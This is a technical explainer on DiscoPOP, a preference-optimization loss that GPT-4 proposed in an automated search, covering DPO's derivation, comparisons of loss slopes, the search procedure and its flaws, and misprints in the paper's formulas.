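# DiscoPOP and the log-ratio modulated preference loss

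## How a preference loss trains a language model

DiscoPOP, short for Discovered Preference Optimization, is a loss function for training large language models on preferences between answers. A loss function gives each training example a number, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. Researchers usually design such functions by hand. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) instead had OpenAI's GPT-4 write about a hundred candidates, and named one of the best DiscoPOP. It mixes two older losses, one logistic and one exponential, in proportions that depend on how far training has already separated the two answers. The team, from Sakana AI, Oxford and Cambridge, posted the paper in June 2024 and presented it later that year in the main track of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

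### Preference pairs and the reference model

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, a chosen answer that a judge preferred, and a rejected answer. The judge can be a person, but Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, that a strong language model now rates the answers in most of the popular datasets.

Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to answer prompts by imitating good examples. A frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, serves as a point of comparison. A language model assigns each answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (word pieces). Preference losses use the logarithm of that probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. For a longer answer, this sum is a large negative number, such as −120.

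### From a reward model to DPO

The older way of using preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has two stages. The first stage fits a reward model, a network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). To connect scores with judgments, it relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

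Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead gives 88%.

The second stage trains the language model, written π, to earn high scores without drifting far from the reference model π_ref. It maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that π itself generates. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there for a reason. The reward model is accurate only for the kind of answers it has seen, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few answers that happen to score well.

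This second stage is expensive, because the model must keep generating fresh answers during training, and it is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

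The best model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the results add up to one. Lambert gives the full proof. Dividing the objective by −β and regrouping the terms gives the KL divergence between π and the distribution above, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the minimum is reached when π equals that distribution.

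As it stands the formula is of little practical use, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But it also works backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is identical for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is β times a single quantity, the log-ratio difference:

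ρ = log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

ρ is how much more the trained model has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. It is zero at the start of training, when the two models are the same. Putting βρ into the Bradley-Terry formula gives σ(βρ), the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred to the rejected one. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

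### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −105. After some training, the model gives them −117 and −114. The chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 3 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 9, so ρ = 3 − (−9) = 12. With β = 0.05, the value Lu and colleagues used in their search, βρ = 0.6. The loss is log(1 + exp(−0.6)) = 0.44, down from log 2 = 0.69 at the start. The predicted probability of the recorded preference has risen from 50% to 65%.

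Yet the trained model still gives the rejected answer about twenty times the probability of the chosen one (a gap of 3 in log-probability). A positive ρ means only that the chosen answer has gained probability relative to the rejected one since training began. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* and add that both answers can lose probability while ρ rises. If training had instead moved the pair's log-probabilities to −125 and −122, the chosen answer would have lost 5 and the rejected one 17, but ρ would still be 12 and the loss 0.44. Lambert considers this fall in both probabilities one of DPO's core problems, because the lost probability has to go to other answers, about which the data contain no information.

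In the original objective, β set the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. DPO uses it to convert a change in log-probability into a predicted preference. If 80% of judges would prefer the chosen answer, the average loss is lowest where σ(βρ) = 0.8, or βρ = 1.39. This requires ρ = 28 when β = 0.05 but only ρ = 2.8 when β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model.

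That hold fails if every judge prefers the same answer, because the DPO loss then keeps falling as ρ grows, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They noted that small samples make the problem worse, since an answer that 80% of judges prefer can easily win every comparison in a small dataset. When a dataset has only one judgment per pair, every pair looks unanimous.

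The Bradley-Terry model adds a further restriction because it gives each answer a single score, which forces the odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B by 4 to 1 and B to C by 4 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 80% of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but the model cannot match all three preference rates. Wills and colleagues proved that a larger network does not remove this kind of error.

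### Other functions of the same quantity

The cancellation does not depend on the logistic function. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to build a training loss from any suitable function f of one number, by applying f to βρ and averaging over the preference pairs. The paper also proves that minimising this loss gives the same model as the two-stage route would if its reward model were trained with the same f. Choosing f therefore amounts to choosing how to fit the hidden reward model.

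The recipe closely resembles classification, the task of sorting examples into two classes. A pair counts as correct when ρ is positive and wrong when it is negative. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong pair and 0 for a correct one, but that function is flat on both sides of zero, so it can't guide changes to the model. Statisticians long ago replaced it with smoother functions, several of which are also used as preference losses.

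DPO uses the logistic loss as a stand-in for accuracy. Wills and colleagues give the standard guarantee for this loss, which is that a model's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible value. A model with an excess loss of 0.005 is therefore within 10 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. The bound is loose, but it means that minimizing the logistic loss also maximizes accuracy.

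SLiC uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βρ), which falls in a straight line as ρ increases and then stays at zero. This is a simplified version of the original loss. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compared the raw log-probabilities of the two answers, with no reference model, and added a separate term that rewards the model for reproducing a target text. That term kept the model near its starting point.

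Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO, which uses a squared loss, for the case where judges always prefer the same answer. In the form (βρ − 1)², the loss is lowest at ρ = 1/β, which is 20 at β = 0.05, and rises beyond that. The original version is lowest at 1/(2β), or 10, so β means something slightly different in the two. They give an example with two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, where judges always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 1 for every β, while the original IPO's optimum gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1.

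The last loss needed here is the exponential loss, exp(−βρ), which is the second component of DiscoPOP. It comes from AdaBoost, a 1990s classification algorithm. Tang and colleagues listed it among the losses that no existing preference method used.

KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does not follow the recipe. It scores each answer on its own as desirable or undesirable, so it can learn from simple approvals and disapprovals, which are easier to collect than preference pairs.

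### Reading a loss by its slope

The slope of a loss curve matters more than its height. Each training step changes the model's weights to lower the loss. By the chain rule, each pair's contribution to the loss gradient is the slope of the loss at the pair's current ρ, multiplied by the gradient of ρ with respect to the weights. The gradient of ρ points in the same direction for every loss in the family, towards a higher log-probability for the chosen answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to this gradient. Two losses can therefore differ only in how strongly they push a given pair's ρ and in whether they push it up or down.

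When the slope of the loss is negative, training raises ρ, which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, as intended. When the slope is zero, the pair produces no update. When the slope is positive, training lowers ρ, and the chosen answer becomes less likely relative to the rejected one.

For DPO the slope is −β·σ(−βρ). With β = 0.05, it is −0.025 at the start, where ρ = 0. It weakens to −0.018 for the pair in the example above, at ρ = 12, and would be −0.032 at ρ = −12. The loss therefore pushes harder on pairs that the model has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they removed this weighting and pushed on all pairs equally.

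The table compares the four losses at β = 0.05. The slopes come from differentiating the formulas.

| Loss | f(βρ) | Slope at ρ = −40 | Slope at ρ = 0 | Slope at ρ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | −0.044 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − βρ) | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (βρ − 1)² | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | −0.37 | −0.05 | −0.007 |

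When ρ is large, the logistic and exponential losses behave almost identically, and both keep pushing ρ higher with diminishing force. The hinge loss stops pushing at ρ = 20, and the squared loss pushes ρ back down beyond that point. According to Tang and colleagues, this behavior at large ρ determines how strongly each method keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The same β can therefore constrain the model more under one loss than under another.

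The logistic and exponential losses diverge when ρ is strongly negative. The slope of the logistic loss, which DPO uses, never exceeds β in magnitude, however badly the model misranks the pair, while the slope of the exponential loss grows without limit. At ρ = −100 the exponential loss has a slope of −7.4, about 150 times DPO's, so a few mislabelled pairs could dominate a training step.

Tang and colleagues approximate any smooth loss near ρ = 0, where all training begins, by f(0) + f′(0)·βρ + ½·f″(0)·(βρ)². If f′(0) is negative, which they require of a valid loss, minimizing the middle term separates the two answers. The last term keeps ρ near zero, and therefore the model near the reference model, as long as the curvature f″(0) is positive.

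### Why designers prefer convex losses

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a smooth loss, this means the slope never decreases as ρ grows, so the pull towards a larger ρ never gets stronger. All four losses in the table are convex, and Lu and colleagues describe the losses people had designed for this task as generally convex.

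These losses are convex partly because they came from classification losses that were chosen as convex substitutes for the flat 0-or-1 loss. Convexity also has a mathematical benefit, which is that any point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is lowest overall. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used this property to prove that IPO has a single best solution for a model whose answer probabilities can be set freely. In a real network, ρ depends on billions of weights in a complicated way, so a convex f does not make the whole training problem convex, but it does guarantee that f itself adds no points that are only locally lowest.

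The Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(βρ))², is one exception. Tang and colleagues list it among convex losses, but a calculation shows that it is not convex. Its slope is steepest at βρ = −0.69 and fades towards zero on both sides, so pairs that are badly out of order have little effect on training. That can be an advantage with noisy data, and the Savage loss has a reputation for coping well with outliers. Its slope is still negative everywhere, so it never pulls a pair in the wrong direction.

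## How GPT-4 searched for new losses

Lu and colleagues ran their search as a long conversation with GPT-4. GPT-4 proposed a loss as Python code, and a program trained a language model with that loss, tested the model, and added the score to the conversation before the next proposal. GPT-4's weights stayed the same throughout, so it could draw only on its general knowledge and the record of earlier attempts.

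Older automated searches were limited to a space of candidates that researchers had defined in advance, such as the weights of a small neural network or the expressions of a special-purpose language. Searching over ordinary code removes that restriction, but it also allows functions that make no sense as preference losses, a few of which reached the training stage.

### The prompts

The system prompt gave GPT-4 the role of "a machine learning researcher who is testing out different RLHF loss functions" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Every reply had to be in JSON with three fields: a "thought" with the reasoning behind the proposal, a "name" for the new loss, and its "code". The prompt included a sample reply that proposed DPO.

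The code received four numbers for each preference pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the trained model and the reference model. GPT-4 could combine them in any way, though most of its proposals began by computing ρ. It could add its own constants, but β had a fixed value, given in the prompt as "self.beta = 0.05". In the prompt, Lu and colleagues also described GPT-4 as "deeply familiar with binary classification losses from the literature" and encouraged it to draw on earlier work. They told it that it would receive a "fitness" for each loss, meaning the trained model's performance on a later task, which they did not name.

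The next message contained the code and fitness of four known losses. DPO's logistic loss scored 7.8875, the hinge loss 7.88125, IPO's squared loss 7.84, and a version of KTO adapted to pairs 7.603. The message ended with a request for the next loss.

Unit tests (small automatic checks) ran the code in each of GPT-4's replies. If a test failed, GPT-4 received the error message and a request to try again. If the code passed, the program trained a model, and GPT-4 received the new fitness with another request. The process continued for about 100 losses over several runs. Sakana AI also tried Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 in place of GPT-4 and found that they could generally write suitable losses too.

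### A training run for every candidate

Every run started from zephyr-7b-gemma-sft, a version of Google's open 7-billion-parameter Gemma model further trained on example conversations. The same model also served as the reference model. The preference pairs came from Argilla DPO Mix 7K, a collection of about 7,000 pairs whose chosen answers were all highly rated.

The rest of the recipe came from the alignment-handbook, a public code collection from Hugging Face. With the DPO loss, this recipe reproduces Zephyr 7B Gemma, which had the best MT-Bench score of any model its size when it came out, so the candidates had a strong baseline to beat. Lu and colleagues swapped in each new loss and kept everything else the same, including a β of 0.05, a learning rate of 5e-7, and two passes through the data.

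Each run used eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Each GPU processed two pairs at a time, and the gradients from eight rounds were added together, so each update used 128 pairs. A run had a little over 100 updates and took about 30 minutes. A hundred runs would take about 50 hours, plus testing time.

Fixed settings make the comparison simple, but they favour losses that resemble DPO. A loss that works best with a different learning rate or β was not tested at its best settings.

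### MT-Bench as a measuring instrument

Each loss's fitness was the trained model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10, and the final score is the average over both turns.

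Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 votes by experts and a similar number from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. When the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in only 2 cases, compared with 21 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was less reliable on maths, accepting a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with ten questions. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced this to 3.

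These results support MT-Bench as a way to tell a good chat model from a poor one. The search had a harder task, ranking models that differed only in their loss function. Zheng and colleagues warned that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences. With 160 graded answers, one extra point on one answer raises the score by 0.00625, which is exactly the gap between the DPO and hinge loss scores in GPT-4's first message.

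### One run from start to finish

Lu and colleagues published the full log of one run, in which GPT-4 made 18 proposals. The unit tests rejected 4, and the other 14 went on to training. The table lists 12 of those 14 in order.

| Proposal | How it changes the DPO loss | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Replaces ρ with ρ − 0.1 | 7.709 |
| Logistic plus hinge | Combines the two losses | 7.7375 |
| Annealed logistic and hinge | Shifts weight to the hinge loss as ρ grows | 7.669 |
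| Squared logistic | Squares the loss | 7.601 |
| Focal | Multiplies the loss by (1 − σ(ρ))² | 7.841 |
| Temperature scaling | Replaces ρ with ρ/2 | 7.869 |
| Label smoothing | Aims for a less confident prediction | 6.425 |
| Decaying weights | Weights pairs by their position in the batch | 7.872 |
| Performance-adaptive decay | Halves the weight when ρ is negative | 7.941 |
| Adaptive decay with margin | As above, with ρ − 0.2 in place of ρ | 7.6125 |
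| Separate margins | Scores the chosen and rejected answers separately | 7.525 |
| Certainty scaling | Multiplies the loss by the distance from the reference model | 7.331 |

Only performance-adaptive decay beat DPO's score of 7.8875. A chart in the paper shows the run's best score rising over six losses, but it starts from the margin loss and leaves out the four known losses. The first five of those six scored below DPO.

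The margin loss happens to show how noisy the fitness scores were. GPT-4 borrowed the idea of a margin from the hinge loss, but a shift of 0.1 is tiny when ρ commonly reaches 10 or more. By calculation, the slope of the margin loss differs from DPO's by at most 0.5% at any ρ, so training with it is practically the same as training with DPO. Its score was still 0.18 lower than DPO's, so most of that gap must come from chance in training, in the model's answers or in the grading.

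The log also contains a loss nearly identical to performance-adaptive decay. It adds a margin, and its slope differs by at most 1% except when ρ lies between 0 and 0.2. Few pairs are likely to stay in that range once training is under way. Performance-adaptive decay scored 7.941 and the version with a margin scored 7.6125, a gap of 0.33. Performance-adaptive decay beat DPO by 0.05, a lead too small to mean much with one training run and one test per loss.

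GPT-4 nevertheless explained every score. It attributed the score of 7.6125 to a margin that was "too punitive" for pairs near the boundary. When the loss with separate margins scored 7.525, GPT-4 again attributed the result to the margins, although they were just as small as before. The larger change was that this loss evaluated each answer on its own.

Some of GPT-4's comments contradicted the scores in the conversation. It described the margin loss as better than the hinge loss and IPO, although the margin loss scored 7.709 and the other two scored 7.881 and 7.84. It also called the logistic-hinge mixture an improvement on the baseline, although the mixture scored 7.7375 and the baseline 7.8875.

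The run's one success came from a similar mistake. GPT-4 proposed decaying weights to give recent examples more influence than old ones. But a pair's position in a shuffled batch has nothing to do with its age, and with two pairs per GPU, the code gave one pair a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 1. The score rose from 7.86875 to 7.871875, a difference of half a point on one answer. GPT-4 took this as a sign that the weighting helped and suggested making it depend on whether the model ranked the pair in the wrong order, which led to performance-adaptive decay.

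Label smoothing went wrong in a different way. In classification, it lowers the target for the right class from 100% to, say, 90%, to keep the model from becoming overconfident. A correctly smoothed loss for preference pairs would be lowest at σ(βρ) = 0.9, or ρ = 44. GPT-4's first attempt failed the unit tests because it returned one number for the whole batch instead of one per pair. The repaired version passed, but it averaged two terms with targets of 0.9 and 0. By calculation, this average is lowest at σ(βρ) = 0.45, where ρ is about −4, so the loss trained the model to slightly favour the rejected answer.

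The loss with label smoothing scored 6.425, the lowest in the log. GPT-4 concluded that label smoothing might not suit preference training and dropped it, although the idea was reasonable and the low score came from a coding error.

Certainty scaling had a different flaw. It multiplied a logistic loss by the average distance that the two log-probabilities had moved from their reference values. That distance is zero at the start of training, so the loss starts at its minimum of zero. Training therefore couldn't lower the loss, and the resulting model was probably close to the starting model.

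Sakana AI wrote that GPT-4's recorded thoughts show "an intelligent thought and composition process". The log partly supports this. GPT-4 recalled relevant techniques, repaired some of its broken code and built new proposals from old ones. Its explanations of the scores were much less reliable, and it used them to decide what to try next.

### Does the feedback help?

The scores were noisy and GPT-4 misread some of them, so the search might have done as well without them. Lu and colleagues tested this on a task that needs less compute, sorting the small images in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 network for five epochs with each loss GPT-4 proposed, then gave GPT-4 the network's accuracy on validation images.

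GPT-4 made about 30 proposals. It started with label smoothing, adjusted it, tried a squared-error loss, and then combined the two ideas, which improved results further. All the losses it discovered beat cross-entropy, the standard loss for this task. The three best also worked in two other network designs and in runs of 100 epochs, so their benefit wasn't limited to the start of training.

When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, GPT-4 found worse losses and made fewer improvements, because it could not identify which ideas to refine. Other changes made little difference to the search's performance, averaged over three runs. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random GPT-4's output is, from 0.1 to 1.0. They also showed GPT-4 only the best earlier losses instead of the full history, sorted these by score or left them unsorted, and included or omitted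 its thoughts and failed code.

So good feedback helps GPT-4. But accuracy over thousands of images is a much steadier measure than the grades of 160 answers. The paper has no matching experiment for preference losses, so it is unknown how much the MT-Bench scores guided that search.

### Seven losses from the catalogue

Lu and colleagues catalogued seven well-performing losses from all the runs. In the table, L, H and E stand for the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. The formulas describe GPT-4's code at β = 0.05. The researchers later rewrote most of them for use with other values of β.

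| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| DBAQL (dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss) | v·log(1 + exp(−βρ/0.9)) + (1 − v)·exp(−0.9βρ), where v = σ(variance of ρ in the batch) |
| AQL (adaptive quantile loss) | q·L + (1 − q)·H, where q = σ(β(m − ρ)) and m = 0.5 + 0.01·(σ(mean of ρ) − 0.5) |
| PADLL (performance-adaptive decay logistic loss) | 0.9·L if ρ ≥ 0, and 0.45·L if ρ < 0 |
| AQFL (adaptive quantile feedback loss) | r·L + (1 − r)·H, where r = σ(0.1·d) and d is the distance between ρ and a threshold |
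| CELL (combined exponential and logistic loss) | 0.5·L + 0.5·E |
| LRML (log-ratio modulated loss, or DiscoPOP) | (1 − σ(ρ))·L + σ(ρ)·E |
| PFL (policy-focused loss) | 0.5·log(1 + exp(−ρ)) if the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability, and 2·max(0, 1 − ρ) otherwise |

Six of the seven new losses combine the logistic loss with the hinge or the exponential loss. All three already existed, and GPT-4 added the rule for combining them.

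PADLL, the winner of the published run, uses the logistic loss alone. It gives half weight to pairs with a negative ρ, on the theory that many of them are outliers or labelling errors. The factor of 0.9 hardly matters, because the training algorithm, AdamW, adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradients. The halving makes the loss jump from 0.31 to 0.62 as ρ rises through zero, and the loss does not fall below 0.31 again until ρ reaches about 18. A pair that is slightly in the wrong order therefore has a lower loss than one that is slightly in the right order. This does no harm, because training follows only the slope of the loss, which still leads it to raise ρ on both sides of the jump.

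CELL is the average of the logistic and exponential losses. It is convex because both of those losses are. It pushes harder than DPO on badly misranked pairs. At ρ = −40, its slope is −0.21, nearly five times as steep as DPO's. DiscoPOP combines the same two losses, but their weights change with ρ.

AQFL mixes the logistic and hinge losses around a moving threshold, which the code computes from the average and spread of ρ in the current batch. A pair at the threshold gets equal parts of both losses. The logistic share grows with distance from the threshold in either direction, reaching 73% at a distance of 10 and 98% at a distance of 40. With only two pairs per GPU, the threshold is computed from just two values of ρ, so it fluctuates from batch to batch.

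Several of the losses are simpler than their code looks. DBAQL computes a moving quantile but never uses it. Its weight v also approaches 1 quickly, so the logistic part has 99% of the weight once the two pairs on a GPU differ in ρ by 3. For most of training, DBAQL is therefore almost the same as DPO with β raised to 0.056, even though it had the highest score in the search. In AQL, m is meant to adapt but always stays between 0.495 and 0.505. "Adaptive quantile" describes these two losses poorly, although Sakana AI found GPT-4's names for its losses surprisingly accurate.

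### What the unit tests missed

The unit tests checked whether the code ran and whether its output had a valid form, with one number for each pair. They did not check whether a loss pushed the model in the right direction, so the faulty label smoothing and certainty scaling reached training. The false lesson about label smoothing probably did more damage than the two runs themselves, which wasted only about an hour of computing.

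*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later applied stricter checks before training. It used a language model to design preference losses for combinatorial optimization, the search for the best of a vast number of possible arrangements, such as the shortest route through 100 cities. A neural network proposes several routes, and any two of different lengths form a preference pair. The shorter route always counts as preferred, so no judge is needed.

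Gu and colleagues searched first for a loss and then for a rule that decides how much each pair counts. Before training, every candidate had to pass the checks that applied to it:

- The code had to complete one training step on dummy data within a time limit, with finite values and gradients.
- When the preferred and less preferred solutions changed places, the gradients had to change sign.
- The loss had to stay nearly the same when all costs were rescaled or shifted by a constant, so that it would not depend on the size of one particular problem.
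- A weighting rule had to give sufficiently different weights to different pairs, since otherwise it would only repeat the equal weighting they had already tested.

Each candidate that passed got one short training run from a fresh network and another from a partly trained one. Its fitness was its average improvement over a standard loss under the same conditions.

The final losses and weighting rules produced better solutions than the hand-designed preference losses in all twelve routing and scheduling tests. For 100 cities, the routes were on average 0.088% longer than the shortest possible, compared with 0.174% for the best hand-designed preference loss. For 1,000 cities, the figures were 9.4% and 10.6%. These comparisons test the method as a whole and do not measure how much the screening contributed. The screening directly saves computation because a bad candidate uses one training step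 instead of a full trial.

Similar checks would have changed the search for DiscoPOP. A test for near-duplicates would have caught the margin loss. The swapping test, as Gu and colleagues describe it, would have caught the faulty label smoothing only on pairs with ρ above 4 or below −4. Between those values, that loss pushes the wrong way both before and after the swap, so its gradients change sign as the test requires. Tang and colleagues set a simpler and stricter rule, requiring a valid loss to have a negative slope at ρ = 0. This rule would have rejected both faulty losses, but also DiscoPOP, whose slope there is positive.

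## The log-ratio modulated loss, term by term

GPT-4's code for DiscoPOP computes the loss in seven lines. The first two subtract the rejected answer's log-probability from the chosen answer's, once for the trained model and once for the reference model. The third takes the difference between those two results, which is ρ. The fourth applies the logistic function to ρ to get a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The next two compute the logistic loss and the exponential loss from βρ. The last line adds the two losses after multiplying the exponential loss by the mixing weight and the logistic loss by one minus that weight.

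For the example pair from the first section, the trained model's log-probabilities differ by −3 and the reference model's by −15, so ρ = 12. The logistic loss is 0.437 and the exponential loss is 0.549. The weight on the exponential loss is σ(12) = 0.99999, so the combined loss is also 0.549.

### The formula and two misprints

As a formula, the loss is

f(ρ) = (1 − σ(βρ/τ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · exp(−βρ)

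with τ = 0.05. GPT-4's code has no τ and uses σ(ρ) as the weight. Lu and colleagues added τ afterwards so that β would multiply ρ everywhere, and the two versions agree at β = 0.05, the value in the search. The calculations below use β = τ = 0.05 unless they give another value.

The paper prints this formula four times, twice with a sign error. Equation 5 and the summary table of losses are correct. Equation 4, which is directly above equation 5 and supposed to equal it, has σ(βρ/τ) − 1 as the first weight, which makes the logistic part negative. At ρ = −40, that version would give −2.127 instead of 2.127. It would keep falling as ρ decreased, so training on a badly misranked pair would make the ranking worse. The NeurIPS version still contains this error.

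Equation 27, in the appendix, reverses the sign inside the exponential. At ρ = 40 it would give 7.389 instead of 0.135, and training would undo correct rankings. Neither error affected the experiments, because the code has the right signs. Sakana AI's *DiscoPOP zephyr 7b gemma*, the page for the released model, defines the loss with the same code. Equation 5 is the version to use when implementing DiscoPOP from the paper.

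### DPO plus an extra term

Rearranging the formula separates DPO from what GPT-4 added to it:

f(ρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · [exp(−βρ) − log(1 + exp(−βρ))]

The first term is the DPO loss. The bracket is positive because log(1 + u) is less than u for every positive u, so the DiscoPOP loss is higher than the DPO loss at every ρ.

When ρ is very negative, the bracket in the extra term grows roughly like exp(−βρ), but the weight shrinks like exp(βρ/τ), which is exp(20βρ). Their product therefore shrinks like exp(19βρ). By ρ = −10 the extra term is only 0.00003, so DiscoPOP is practically identical to the logistic loss.

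When ρ is large and positive, the weight is close to 1, so DiscoPOP is close to the exponential loss. The exponential loss, in turn, approaches the logistic loss used by DPO. With u = exp(−βρ), the exponential loss is u and the logistic loss is log(1 + u), which is about u − u²/2 when u is small. The two therefore differ by about half of exp(−2βρ), which vanishes much faster than either loss. DiscoPOP thus approaches DPO for large positive ρ as well as large negative ρ.

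| ρ | Weight of the exponential loss | Logistic loss (DPO) | Exponential loss | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0% | 2.127 | 7.389 | 2.127 |
| −20 | 0% | 1.313 | 2.718 | 1.313 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.974 | 1.649 | 0.974 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.826 | 1.284 | 0.829 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.576 | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.474 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.313 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
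| 40 | 100% | 0.127 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

The weight rises from 1% to 99% between ρ = −4.6 and ρ = 4.6, a narrow range given that ρ commonly reaches values of 10 or more. The DiscoPOP and DPO losses differ most near ρ = 2.4, by 0.23, and they differ by more than 0.01 only between ρ = −3.7 and ρ = 38. They therefore differ mainly near zero, where DiscoPOP has a small hump, and on pairs that the model ranks correctly by a moderate margin.

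DiscoPOP's right-hand tail is nearly the same as DPO's, so it also never stops pushing ρ upwards. On a toy problem with unanimous judges, Tang and colleagues found that losses with tails that fade this slowly were more likely to drive the model towards giving the same answer every time, so DiscoPOP should share this weakness with DPO.

### Which pairs get a stronger push

Lu and colleagues explain the design by describing the loss at the two extremes of ρ. They write that when ρ is large and positive, the exponential term dominates, which "emphasizes larger differences more strongly". When ρ is very negative, the logistic loss dominates, which they say "can handle moderate differences well".

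The slopes do not support the first half of this explanation. The exponential loss is known for its emphasis because it is steep where ρ is negative, but at ρ = −40 DiscoPOP gives it a weight of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. When ρ is large and positive, the exponential loss has nearly all the weight, but it flattens as ρ grows, from a slope of −0.030 at ρ = 10 to −0.007 at ρ = 40. Larger positive differences therefore get less emphasis, as they do under DPO.

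A comparison with DPO at the same ρ gives a more accurate description. Outside the switching zone the weight barely changes, so the slope of DiscoPOP is just the slope of whichever loss is in charge. On the right, that is −β·exp(−βρ) for DiscoPOP and −β·σ(−βρ) for DPO. Since σ(−βρ) equals exp(−βρ)/(1 + exp(−βρ)), dividing one by the other leaves

slope of DiscoPOP / slope of DPO = 1 + exp(−βρ)

This ratio would be 2 at ρ = 0, but the changing weight alters it there. With the full formula, the ratio peaks at 1.72 near ρ = 5.6, then falls to 1.37 at ρ = 20 and 1.14 at ρ = 40. Where ρ is well below 0, the ratio is 1 because both losses are logistic. DiscoPOP therefore pushes hardest, relative to DPO, on pairs that the model has only recently begun to rank correctly. "Correctly" here means that ρ is positive. The model may still give the rejected answer a higher probability, as in the first section's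 example.

GPT-4's code comment about the weight is also slightly inaccurate. It describes the weight as based on "log ratio magnitudes", but the weight depends on the sign of ρ as well as its size. The weight is near 0 at ρ = −40 and near 1 at ρ = 40, although the magnitude is the same. The paper does not include GPT-4's reasoning for this loss, because the published log comes from another run.

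That log does contain a similar loss, the annealed logistic and hinge loss, which uses the same weights but replaces the exponential loss with the hinge loss. GPT-4 designed it so that the logistic loss would guide early training and the hinge loss would take over later, with a low ρ as a sign that a pair was still at the early stage. Near zero the hinge and exponential losses are almost identical, because exp(−βρ) is close to 1 − βρ there. They differ more farther from zero, since the hinge loss's gradient becomes zero at ρ = 20. The hinge version scored 7.669 on MT-Bench and DiscoPOP scored 7.916. This gap of 0.25 is smaller than the 0.33 between two nearly identical losses in the same search, so it is weak evidence about which of the two losses combines better with the logistic loss.

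### PADLL and CELL

PADLL changes the balance between right and wrong rankings more explicitly, by halving the loss when ρ is negative. CELL combines DiscoPOP's two component losses with fixed, equal weights. Its slope is 1 + ½·exp(−βρ) times DPO's at every ρ, so the exponential loss keeps its influence when ρ is negative. The table gives each slope as a multiple of DPO's.

| ρ | DPO slope | DiscoPOP | PADLL | CELL |
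|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −0.044 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 4.69 |
| −20 | −0.037 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 2.36 |
| −10 | −0.031 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.82 |
| 10 | −0.019 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
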